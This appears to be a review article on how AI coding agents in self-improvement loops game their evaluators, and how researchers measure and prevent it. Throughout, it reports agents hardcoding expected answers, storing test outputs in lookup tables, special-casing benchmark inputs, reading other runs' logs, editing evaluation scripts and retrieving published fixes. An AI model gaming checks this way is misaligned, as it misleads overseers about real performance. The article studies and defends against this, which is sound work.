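For every recording the program got wrong, the failure report printed the verses the evaluator expected, and Codex wrote those verses into the code. Claude saw the same reports but refused to add special cases and described its remaining failures as "structurally unwinnable". Neither agent broke a rule, because the instructions did not forbid storing answers.

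The researchers measured this by counting the distinct six-digit strings in each final program, because verse identifiers in this dataset have that format. This method did not require them to judge anyone's intentions. The count may include a few legitimate constants, such as a chapter boundary.

Two of the Codex runs scored lower, and so better, than the official answers would have. The official answers would have scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. A score below that does not prove gaming, since a program can legitimately resolve those two recordings differently. Still, a developer who knows the official answers' score can use it as a simple warning sign for results that are too good.

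### Study 2: four changes at once

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues changed the setup in four ways:

- **Held-out recordings.** The agents worked on 151 recordings. The researchers kept the other 107 and scored the final programs on them.
- **No expected answers.** The failure report stopped printing the correct verses.
- **Disclosure.** The instructions told both agents that held-out recordings existed and that memorised answers would not carry over to them.
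- **Isolated runs.** Each run started in a fresh copy of the project, without the history or logs of any other run.

The researchers tightened the isolation after some early attempts went wrong. One Codex run had used a shared Git database to read old logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Claude had twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, though no later run loaded them. The researchers discarded and repeated the contaminated runs.

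The hardcoded identifiers disappeared, but it is unclear which change was responsible. Codex no longer had a convenient list of printed answers to copy, and the warning gave it a reason not to copy one. The held-out recordings could not have influenced an agent that did not know about them, although they would have exposed the hack afterwards. Separating these effects would require repeating the study with one change at a time, and the researchers suggest starting with disclosure.

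Their conclusion nevertheless says that memorisation vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", which the experiment does not establish. There is some reason to think disclosure mattered, though. The evaluator ran inside the agent's copy of the project, so a determined agent could probably still have found the answers for the visible recordings on disk.

| Run | Visible score | Held-out total | Held-out detection + split |
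|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

Codex's core algorithm did better than Claude's on the held-out recordings, with an average detection and split error of 0.085 against 0.121. After the first study, the researchers had expected Codex's programs to transfer badly. Codex still tuned hard to the visible recordings, but this made little difference on the held-out ones. Its first run lowered the visible score to 0.0075 and its second only to 0.0451, yet their held-out detection and split errors were almost the same.

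The visible–hidden gap is therefore a poor way to rank programs. Codex 1 had a larger gap than any of the three Claude runs, but it beat two of them on held-out recordings.

### One recording worth half a point

The ranking flips on the held-out total, where Claude averages 0.121 and Codex 0.251, because Codex's second run mistook one non-recitation for a recitation. The held-out set contained only two non-recitations, so this one mistake produced an abstention error of 0.5. It added 0.167 to Codex's three-run average, more than the 0.130 difference between the agents.

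By comparison, naming the wrong verses for one of the 105 held-out recitations adds 1/105, or about 0.01, to the detection error. One accepted non-recitation therefore counts about as much against the score as 50 misidentified recitations. This strict penalty was a side effect of dividing by two, though a developer might want one that strict.

The same mistake distorts other results in the paper. The researchers had predicted that Codex's visible–hidden gap would be much larger than Claude's, and they report it as 4.5 times as large (0.231 against 0.052). Without the abstention error, Codex's gap is about 0.065, only a quarter larger than Claude's.

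They also report that the best agent-built program scored 0.079, about ten times better than the 0.760 of the hand-built pipeline it replaced. But much of that gap comes from the old pipeline misjudging one of the two non-recitations. On detection and split alone, the scores are 0.079 and 0.260, a threefold improvement, which is still large. The new program names the right verses for 94.3% of the recitations, up from 82.9%, and it now runs in the product. The researchers picked it by its held-out score, though, so that score probably overstates its performance a little.

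Reporting the three errors separately would prevent these misreadings, but showing which agent is better at abstaining would take more non-recitations. There are only two, so a different weight or a hard limit would rest on just as little evidence.

### Five rules and their limits

Askarbekuly and colleagues draw five rules from these failures:

1. Hold out data that the loop never touches, score the final programs on it yourself, and report the gap for every run.
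2. Let failure reports repeat the inputs and the program's own answers, but never the correct ones.
3. Isolate each run by what is physically present in its copy of the project. Instructions are not enough.
4. Check the agent's own tools for channels between runs, such as persistent memory and global settings.
5. Report the components of the score, and write down hypotheses before the runs.

The evidence comes from one task and three runs per agent. With so few runs, even a complete separation between the agents' results gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The two agents also ran on different days, and one of them had helped write the test setup. The researchers do not claim that Codex or Claude has a lasting tendency either way, and newer versions may behave differently. Their strongest evidence is the code itself, where anyone can count the stored identifiers.

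### Other ways for answers to leak

The second rule covers what the evaluator prints, but a candidate program can print things too. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes such a leak in a version of the Berkeley task of placing a model's experts on graphics processors. The evaluator scored each placement on the next recorded workload, which the program was supposed to predict. But the agent received everything a candidate printed, and the workloads came in the same order every time. Some candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained the answers. This raised the score to 0.201, while the best program that didn't use the leak reached 0.153.

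The researchers now withhold printed output and error messages from the agent. This closes the leak, but it also removes information that an honest agent would use for debugging.

Answers can also reach an agent through its prompt. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this for an agent that extracts figures from technical datasheets. The agent's prompt included the specification used for grading, and the people who prepared the tasks had paraphrased many of the answers in a description field. The fix was to include only fields on an approved list. This is safer than deleting known leaks one by one, because a new field stays hidden until somebody approves it.

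### How much detail an agent needs

This leaves open how much an agent should learn about the cases it failed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested minimal feedback by telling agents only whether each new machine-learning model they trained beat the best one so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on held-out data as agents that saw the numerical score, or slightly better.

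Such sparse feedback also limits overfitting in a way that can be calculated. Suppose an agent makes T attempts. The first always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement there are at most N = C(T − 1, j − 1) possible feedback histories, the number of ways to place the other improvements among the other attempts. The agent's model can depend on the validation data only through this history. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n validation examples, the validation error then differs from the true error by at most

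ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

except with probability δ. With 50 attempts, seven improvements, 5,000 examples and an overall failure probability of 5%, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With only 107 examples, the number of held-out recordings in the Quran study, it would reach 32 points. A gate that reveals one bit per attempt is therefore fairly safe with a large hidden test set, but the guarantee is of little use with a small one.

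Numerical scores did not cause overfitting in these experiments either. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Because the access and the prompt changed together, this result also can't be attributed to either change alone.

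One bit of feedback may be enough when an agent already knows many good strategies and only has to choose among them, but debugging a robot takes more. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve programs for simulated robot arms and varied the reports on training episodes. The initial programs succeeded in 3% of held-out cases. Success rose to 25% with a report on each whole episode, 36% with a report on each motion, and 52% with a report on each meaningful step, such as locating an object.

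In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench, and the program misjudged the position of the wrench's ring. Agents that saw only the outcome kept repairing the final movement and reached 7%, while agents that saw each step found the real error and reached 90%. But when the task was to pack syringes, the outcome already showed what was wrong, and agents did better with reports on whole episodes (90%) than with reports on steps (50%).

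These reports explain a failure without supplying an answer to copy. An accurate explanation can still come too late or have too little effect on the score. In one run from *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, the final feedback included a comment that a dashboard switched between stored panels instead of computing them from the data. The score was still 92 out of 100, so the agent had little reason to act on the comment. The finished agent averaged 40.6 on held-out requests, compared with 55.8 for the version it started from.

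### Full records for every molecule

A loop from October 2026 shows the agent nearly everything about every case. Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Optimizer*, used it to speed up molecular relaxation, which means moving the atoms of a molecule until they reach a low-energy arrangement. Each step requires a calculation of the forces on the atoms, and in accurate quantum-chemical methods these calculations take most of the time. The agents therefore edited Sella, an open-source relaxation program, to make it use fewer of them. The primary score is

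C = (1/N) Σ nᵢ / nᵢʳᵉᶠ

where nᵢ is the number of force calculations for molecule i and nᵢʳᵉᶠ is the number that Sella needs.

A program could lower C by stopping too early, so the acceptance gate also requires that molecules lose, on average, at least as much energy as with Sella. A candidate must meet this condition and improve C on 469 training molecules, then again on 465 validation molecules.

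After each evaluation, the agent received a record for every molecule, including its final energy and atom positions. A program that recognised a molecule could have started from the stored positions and finished almost at once, much as Codex's programs returned stored verses. The instructions forbade code that recognises particular molecules, but only the agent enforced this. The agent also saw the validation records, so the second part of the gate would not have stopped a program that stored positions from both sets.

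Tsypin and colleagues therefore tested the final programs on four sets of molecules the agents had never seen. The table gives the programs' number of force calculations as a percentage of Sella's, by the model that ran the search.

| Held-out set | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 drug-like molecules | 73.3 | 80.9 | 99.3 |
| 673 dipeptides | 65.3 | 78.1 | 100.5 |
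| 475 amino acid–ligand pairs | 69.8 | 92.6 | 148.8 |
| 100 molecules surrounded by water | 39.9 | 118.8 | 239.9 |

The Fable program's savings can't come from stored answers, because they hold on all four sets. They also held when the researchers switched to a more accurate method of calculating forces, which the search had never used. So detailed records did not prevent general improvements, but there was no comparison run without them, so nobody knows how much they helped.

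The other two programs passed the same gate many times and still did worse than Sella on molecules in water. The training and validation sets contained single molecules and pairs, but no molecule surrounded by water, so the gate could not detect this loss. Some of the loss may also come from the comparison, because the agents started from a slower configuration of Sella than the one in the table. But the Astra program had switched to the faster configuration during the search, so its other changes probably caused its extra calculations.

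The gate's energy condition applied only to the average, so even the successful program passed with losses on some molecules. It ended more than one kilocalorie per mole above Sella's final energy on 19% of the amino acid–ligand pairs and 38% of the molecules in water, but larger gains on other molecules offset these losses.

Developers can also filter the records before the agent reads them. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the agent gets one package per round with cleaned-up transcripts and the results for each task, but it doesn't see external test results. The loop can pause so a person can read and comment on the answers before the next round.

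### Whether people prefer the higher score

Held-out tests can confirm that a score carries over to new cases, but not that it measures what people want. In *When does autoresearch need a human?*, Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, tested this on an autoresearch run. The agent tuned how a small chat model was trained on pairs of responses. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the response marked as better. An untrained model scores 0.5 by construction.

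The agent ran its loop alone for 50 experiments. A researcher then asked the same model to review them and propose something new. This took about five minutes of human time and led to two more recipes. About 300 participants compared responses from the resulting models, making 1,507 judgements.

| Recipe | Held-out metric | Preferred to untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A: default | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2–61.0) |
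| B: agent alone | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2–60.8) |
| C: after the researcher's prompt | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6–74.2) |
| D: C with a larger trainable part | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9–67.9) |

The metric separated the two clearly better recipes, C and D, from the other two, but it was less useful for choosing between them. D scored higher on the metric, but C came first in a ranking based on all comparisons. When participants compared the two directly, D won 52.1% of the time, which is too close to 50% to show which is better.

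Prolific describes the 0.80 rank correlation between metric and preference as strong. But with only four recipes, a random order would reach at least 0.80 one time in six.

GPT-4 labeled both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. Prolific suggests that recipe D learned more of GPT-4's bias toward long, structured answers, and some participants complained about length. More held-out pairs labeled by GPT-4 would not reveal this, because the labels would favor the same kind of answer. Prolific's explanation is unproven, though, because the results for C and D were close. Prolific also retrained the models for longer before showing their responses to participants, so the participants may not have judged exactly the same models that the metric was computed on.

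## Kernel, algorithm and whole-program studies: visible scores compared with hidden ones

The recitation-checker experiment was too small to show how often a loop's gains disappear on hidden tests. Researchers at Weco AI, which builds research agents, measured this across thousands of runs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints that study and extends the comparison of visible and hidden scores from short pieces of code to whole programs.

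### Kernels that are fast only on their own

The ICLR study covers two benchmarks. The researchers call the visible evaluation the proxy task and the hidden one the real task.

| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each compute one operation of a neural network | Algorithms for 10 contest problems, such as packing and scheduling |
| Proxy task | Run the kernel alone and measure its speed | Solve a limited set of test cases |
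| Real task | Train a complete model with the kernel and measure the training speed | Solve the full hidden set |

Each run lasted 100 steps and used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tested a plain loop and four configurations in which the agent sometimes reviewed its own work. They counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. Across all experiments, they found reward hacking in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations.

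A single edit can make a kernel faster when it runs on its own but useless for training. For example, an agent can switch off gradients, the values that a training program needs to adjust the model's weights.

But a legitimate speedup can disappear too. If an operation takes up 1% of the training time and a new kernel runs it 1.2 times as fast, training takes about 0.17% less time, which a slightly noisy measurement can miss. The researchers set the threshold at exactly 1.0, so they would count this kernel as hacking whenever the measured training speed came out the same or slightly lower. On ALE-Bench, they equate hacking with overfitting to the visible cases, which can happen without cheating.

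The two rates therefore measure how often a visible gain brought no gain on a more realistic task, but not how often an agent gamed the score. They also don't measure how large the discrepancy was. In the plain loop, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%, against 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5), but the largest average difference between visible and real improvement.

### From 10 steps to 100

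Reported reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The body of the paper describes these figures as the difference between the success rates on the proxy task and the real task. The 73.8% figure also comes from runs of 100 steps, but it is a different measure.

Visible speedups clearly became common much faster than real ones, but this doesn't mean that each speedup became less trustworthy. Only runs with a visible speedup can count as hacking, and fewer runs have one after 10 steps than after 100. Suppose 40% of runs have a visible speedup after 10 steps and 80% after 100, and 70% of these speedups are worthless at both points. The share of hacking runs then doubles from 28% to 56%, although a speedup found late is as likely to be real as one found early.

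The researchers think that most of the legitimate gains come from early steps and that later steps increasingly select exploits. This is plausible because the best visible speedups kept growing even when the real ones did not. To confirm it, they would have to report what share of visible speedups was worthless at each step.

### Asking the agent to review its own work

In the configurations with self-review, the model receives the history of its run, including code changes and scores, and assesses whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If it flags exploitation, later prompts include a warning. The scores and the acceptance gate stay the same. The table gives the share of hacking runs, pooled across all three models.

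| When the agent reviews its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the four schedules lowered the KernelBench rate, by 17 and 19 points. It is unclear why about 15 reviews per run should help when 10 or 20 do not, so someone should repeat this experiment before developers rely on that schedule. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because the review comes just when an exploit would be rewarded, but this schedule raised the rate on ALE-Bench by 21 points. There were only ten ALE-Bench problems, so chance may explain some of these differences.

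A lower rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have replaced worthless speedups with real ones or may have found fewer speedups of any kind. Whatever the agent concludes in its review, the loop still selects the version with the best visible score.

### Selecting agents on hidden scores

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of another, which then worked on a set of optimization tasks and saw only the visible scores. The system kept a rewrite only if the resulting programs did better on hidden data than the current agent's. In an eight-day run, it kept seven of 99 rewrites. In that run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the visible scores, so a system that selected on those scores could have kept them.

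The researchers then tested for hacking on kernel tasks not used in the selection. There were only 38 test cases. The original agent hacked in 21 of them (55%) and the final one in 12 (32%), while an agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years hacked in 15 (39%). These rates are not comparable with the ICLR study's, because Srikanth and colleagues counted a kernel as hacking if its visible speedup exceeded 2% and either less than half of that speedup remained in training or the kernel crashed there.

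The researchers don't know which rewrites made the difference. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts that tells the model about the hidden scoring and asks for solutions that generalize. This resembles the disclosure in the recitation-checker experiment. The final agent also patched a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. They present this as a repair, but an agent that can edit its scoring script could also corrupt it.

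### SpecBench: features that work only separately

SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check a single feature. The hidden tests check these features in combination. The specification mentions such combined use, and the reference solution passes every test, so the tasks are solvable.

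In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test requires all three in one query. Many agents wrote separate code for each command, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. One such database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues measure this with the visible–hidden gap. Their score is the share of tests passed, so this database has a gap of 65 percentage points. They ran about 2,000 experiments with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent which they ran with several other models. All models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely.

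Zhao and colleagues found that the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the paper also gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. However, length is only a rough predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

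The clearest case of gaming came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its submitted "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

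### More search and more tests

Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies. One follows Karpathy's rule of keeping the best version so far. Another, called Linear, refines a single version and returns the last result. The third, AIDE, is a tree search that can explore several lines of development and expands the most promising version.

None of the three was consistently better. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was between 43 and 48 points under all three. With Codex, Karpathy's rule led to the largest gap and AIDE to the highest hidden score. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

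Longer runs did not close the gap either. The average gap for the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout, and among the worst runs it often grew. An agent can raise its visible score by fixing one failed visible test after another without building the shared structure that the features need.

Showing the agent some tests that combine features reduced the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. The researchers conclude that such tests help an agent that has the ability but lacked the feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too difficult for it.

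### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap between visible and hidden test scores as a measure of reward hacking. They argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a positive gap must come from gaming the visible tests. But they also found that weaker models have larger gaps, which suggests another explanation. When a program passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is close to the share of hidden tests it fails, and weaker models would fail more of those even if no model gamed the visible tests.

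Tests that combine features are also harder to pass for programs written without gaming the tests. Suppose each feature of a program works with 95% probability, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs four features passes only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, a gap of 14 points. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so we should expect the gap to grow with size in these programs too.

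The best evidence for this explanation is a compiler in the paper's appendix. Claude Opus 4.6 built the 186,000-line program under human supervision, and its developer tested it on a large collection of GCC's test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming the visible tests can't have caused this gap, because SpecBench wasn't used during development.

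Almost all of this gap came from invalid C programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. About a fifth of the hidden tests for this task check that the compiler rejects such programs, while the visible tests cover only ordinary language features. The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs. Zhao and colleagues regard this as reward hacking against GCC's tests, but it can be described more simply as a failure in a part of the specification that nobody had tested.

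A small gap can be misleading too. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both the visible and the hidden tests, so its gap is zero. Developers should therefore look at the hidden score first and use the gap only to see how much the visible score overstates the compiler's performance.

The researchers also read some of the programs and sorted the failures by cause. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features did not work together or the program missed edge cases, and the paper says the SQL failure was not deliberate. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the gap, which measures test outcomes, from direct observation of stored answers or altered tests.

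### Evidence that would separate the two

If the agent isn't capable enough, the developer needs a stronger model or an easier task. If the agent stores answers, the developer needs to change what the agent can see or how the evaluator scores it.

Adding new tests of single features to SpecBench, as easy as the visible tests, would help to separate these cases. The compiler with stored outputs would fail the new tests, while the SQL database would probably pass them and still fail the combined tests. The drop in score from the visible tests to the new ones would measure how closely the program fits the visible cases, and any further drop on the combined tests would measure how badly the features work together.

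In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the input values in the benchmark's tests. One kernel by GPT-5.5 was supposed to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Instead, it checked whether the input had the same dimensions as the benchmark's test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. This gave correct results on the original tests, which contained no negative numbers, and a 374x speedup. The kernel's output is wrong when the signs of the inputs are reversed.

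The same study shows that a score can be inflated without gaming. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 under the stricter evaluation, so its kernels were slower on average than the standard PyTorch code. Most of this drop came from a fairer baseline, because the original benchmark had run PyTorch without a common hardware acceleration mode. The fairer baseline alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the new inputs alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. Each model wrote five independent versions of a kernel without feedback, and the researchers scored the fastest correct one, so these figures don't come from an improvement loop.

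Reading the code can identify causes that test results leave open. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three models optimize kernels for Apple computers in a loop that kept the better version each time. The search used certain configurations, such as particular input sizes, and Gallego scored the final program once on a hidden configuration. Of 53 programs with a visible speedup of at least 5%, 16 did not carry the gain over. Gallego examined each of them:

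| Cause | Programs |
|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured configurations at the expense of others | 9 |
| Wrong results on a configuration that the search never ran | 2 |
| Strategy that suited the visible data | 3 |
| Real improvement, but the hardware was already at its limit | 2 |

In one task, all the visible configurations had the parameter d = 2. Claude Opus 4.7 added a special path for this value, which it called "the benchmark case". This made the kernel eight times faster when d = 2 but 10% slower on the hidden configuration. The instructions forbade hardcoding such values, but the code technically complied because it read the value at run time before choosing the special path.

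The code does not always show whether an optimization was honest, though. Another kernel had no special path, but it ran three times slower on the hidden configuration because a rewritten subroutine used too much of the processor's fast storage. The model never mentioned that configuration in its reasoning. Gallego counts this kernel among the nine, but a developer could just as well call it an honest optimization with an unnoticed side effect.

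Gallego also found gaming that produced no gap between visible and hidden scores. Three task descriptions had accidentally named the hidden configuration, and four final programs contained a special code path for it and passed the hidden test. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the runs, these paths disappeared. In one task, speed on the hidden configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original.

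An agent's own words can show that it was aware of taking a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two judges labeled 681 runs as reward hacking, and in 404 of them the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. Agents in the other 277 runs may also have been aware without saying so.

Some benchmarks build evidence of gaming into the task so that it doesn't have to be inferred from the agent's behavior. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts, such as a hidden solution, and automatically records whether the agent uses them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) contrasts its own tasks, which have honest solutions, with those of ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass only by exploiting the tests. Taking a shortcut is stronger evidence that an agent prefers gaming if the same agent can also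 solve the task honestly.

Inability and gaming can also occur together. In the C compiler run, Codex could write a compiler that passed about half the visible tests, and it used the table of stored outputs to make up for what it had not managed to build. A stronger model might not have needed the table.

### Judges, hidden tests and file checks

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judges the final code. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 difficult contest problems and let them read and edit the visible tests. A person then reviewed the programs that any method had flagged.

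Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics, partial methods that happen to work on many test cases. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case, so relying on held-out tests alone would have wrongly flagged them as cheating. Held-out tests also missed some problems. Three heuristic programs by Claude Code passed every held-out test, and in some runs an agent stored a few answers but failed even the visible tests.

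The judge did much better. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known hack, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Gabor and colleagues found that adding held-out tests helped very little. However, the data used to compare the judges contained only 12 confirmed hacks, and the reviewers only spot-checked programs that no method had flagged. Contest solutions are also short. The researchers cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on real software projects, and some SpecBench programs would be far longer still.

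Agents rarely edited the test files. Gemini changed the test script once, although its solution was correct, and deleted it five times after the tests had passed.

Nine problems had faulty or overly strict tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Codex stored answers in four of these nine, but in only one of the other 145. The sample is small, but it suggests that correcting the evaluator may prevent more hacking than a better detector would.

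Held-out tests are still necessary, because a program can fail to work even when a judge finds no cheating. Tests and judges also catch different problems. After Zhang and colleagues applied their new inputs and the fairer baseline, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language-model judges agreed in flagging six of them, and a manual review confirmed that four were hacks.

Shortcuts can also keep working when the test inputs change. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes a competition team whose loop had built ten shortcuts that relied on fixed properties of the test inputs. The team estimated that a new evaluator with fresh inputs would have broken only six of them. It counted all ten as cheating, banned them and removed 44 results.

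### What a detected rate can show

Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, report on detection in live competitions, where people and coding agents submitted kernels for AMD processors and the evaluation code was public. Their system, KernelGuard, combines three kinds of checks:

- **Fixed rules.** Experts wrote an initial set of patterns that indicate known exploits.
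- **Physical limits.** The system checks for kernels that appear to run faster than the hardware allows.
- **A language-model judge.** It investigates submissions with tools, and its most confident findings become new fixed rules, which are cheaper to run and easier to inspect.

Before Baslak and colleagues integrated KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. Participants may have stopped cheating because their exploits no longer worked. They may also have moved to exploits that KernelGuard doesn't recognise.

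The detected rate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose 3.8% of submissions are hacks in both periods. If the checks catch nine in ten of them at first, they flag about 3.4% of all submissions. If participants then switch to tricks that the checks catch only one time in ten, the flagged share falls to about 0.4%. The mix of participants and competitions may also have changed during the 32 days, and one person can submit the same hack many times.

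Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 14.5% of submissions after automatic checks and a model's review of the code. The largest group of rejected kernels used lower numerical precision than the task required. Without this group, the rate would be about 8%. The table shows how much the definitions vary, even though all five rates concern GPU kernels.

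| Source | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Visible speedup without faster training | Optimizations | 73.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues, original agent | Less than half of the speedup survives in training, or a crash | Kernel and model pairs | 55% |
| Gallego | Visible speedup that does not carry over | Programs with a visible speedup | 30% |
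| *SOL-ExecBench* | Flagged by automatic checks or a model's review | Submissions | 14.5% |
| Baslak and colleagues, before KernelGuard | Hacked submissions | Submissions | 3.45% |

The agents, tasks and lengths of search differ as well, so the table can't show which system cheats most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers report what they counted, how they decided what was an exploit, how many independent runs they made, whether the agent could inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

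For a live system such as KernelGuard, two further checks would make the fall in the rate more informative. The organisers could run the current rules on all the earlier submissions, so that the same detector covers both periods, and review a random sample of unflagged submissions by hand. If 3% of unflagged submissions were hacks, a sample of 300 would contain about nine.

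## Machine-learning engineering tasks: what locking the evaluator prevents

KernelGuard and the model judges check for cheating in code that an agent has already submitted. Developers can also restrict what the agent can edit and read, so that some kinds of cheating can't raise the score. In machine-learning engineering, an agent changes a training script to raise a model's test metric. The restrictions matter a great deal there because the test data and the script that computes the metric are often in the same folder as the code the agent edits.

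In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what each restriction prevents. They built three small tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and classifying sentences by sentiment. In every episode, the agent proposes edits in a fresh workspace, and a program applies them, trains the model and computes the metric. Atinafu and Cohen distinguish tampering, where the agent changes how the metric is computed or reported, from leakage, where the training code reads the test data or its labels.

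To detect tampering, they use a hash, a fingerprint of the evaluation script that changes if anyone edits the file. To detect leakage, they log the files the code opens. They also compare the reported metric with one from a clean copy of the scoring code, but they don't count a mismatch alone as cheating. Mismatches occurred in 11 of 240 unrestricted control episodes in which the agent had changed nothing.

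The table shows the results under four access conditions. The scripted attacks tried both kinds of cheating every time, while the ordinary agents were told only to improve the metric.

| Access condition | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents cheat successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Score comes from a protected evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
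| Training code can't read test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so protecting the evaluator was enough to stop them. However, their 50% rate of attempted tampering is weak evidence about current agents. The tested agents ran on TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small, old models, and Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the evaluation script as attempted tampering, though a weak model may make such an edit by accident. The rate also pools two agent designs in equal numbers, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never.

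Protecting the evaluator increased the median running time of the ordinary agents by 25–31%, so a night that would fit 100 experiments would fit only 76 to 80. Blocking only the test data added a few percent, and both protections together added about 2% when the agent made no edits. The protections are also incomplete, because the file log can miss reads by other programs that the training code starts. Atinafu and Cohen therefore recommend enforcing the restrictions through the operating system.

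### Answers outside the evaluator

A protected evaluator correctly computes the metric for any model it receives. If the model has trained on the test labels, its test accuracy is high, even though it may fail on new data. Agents can also find answers in a repository's history, on the public web or, as in the recitation-checker experiment, in failure reports.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes a coding agent and sells one of the models it tested, Composer 2.5. The main benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, consists of bugs in public software that developers have since fixed. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The agent had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

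Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloads from approved software registries. The table also includes SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
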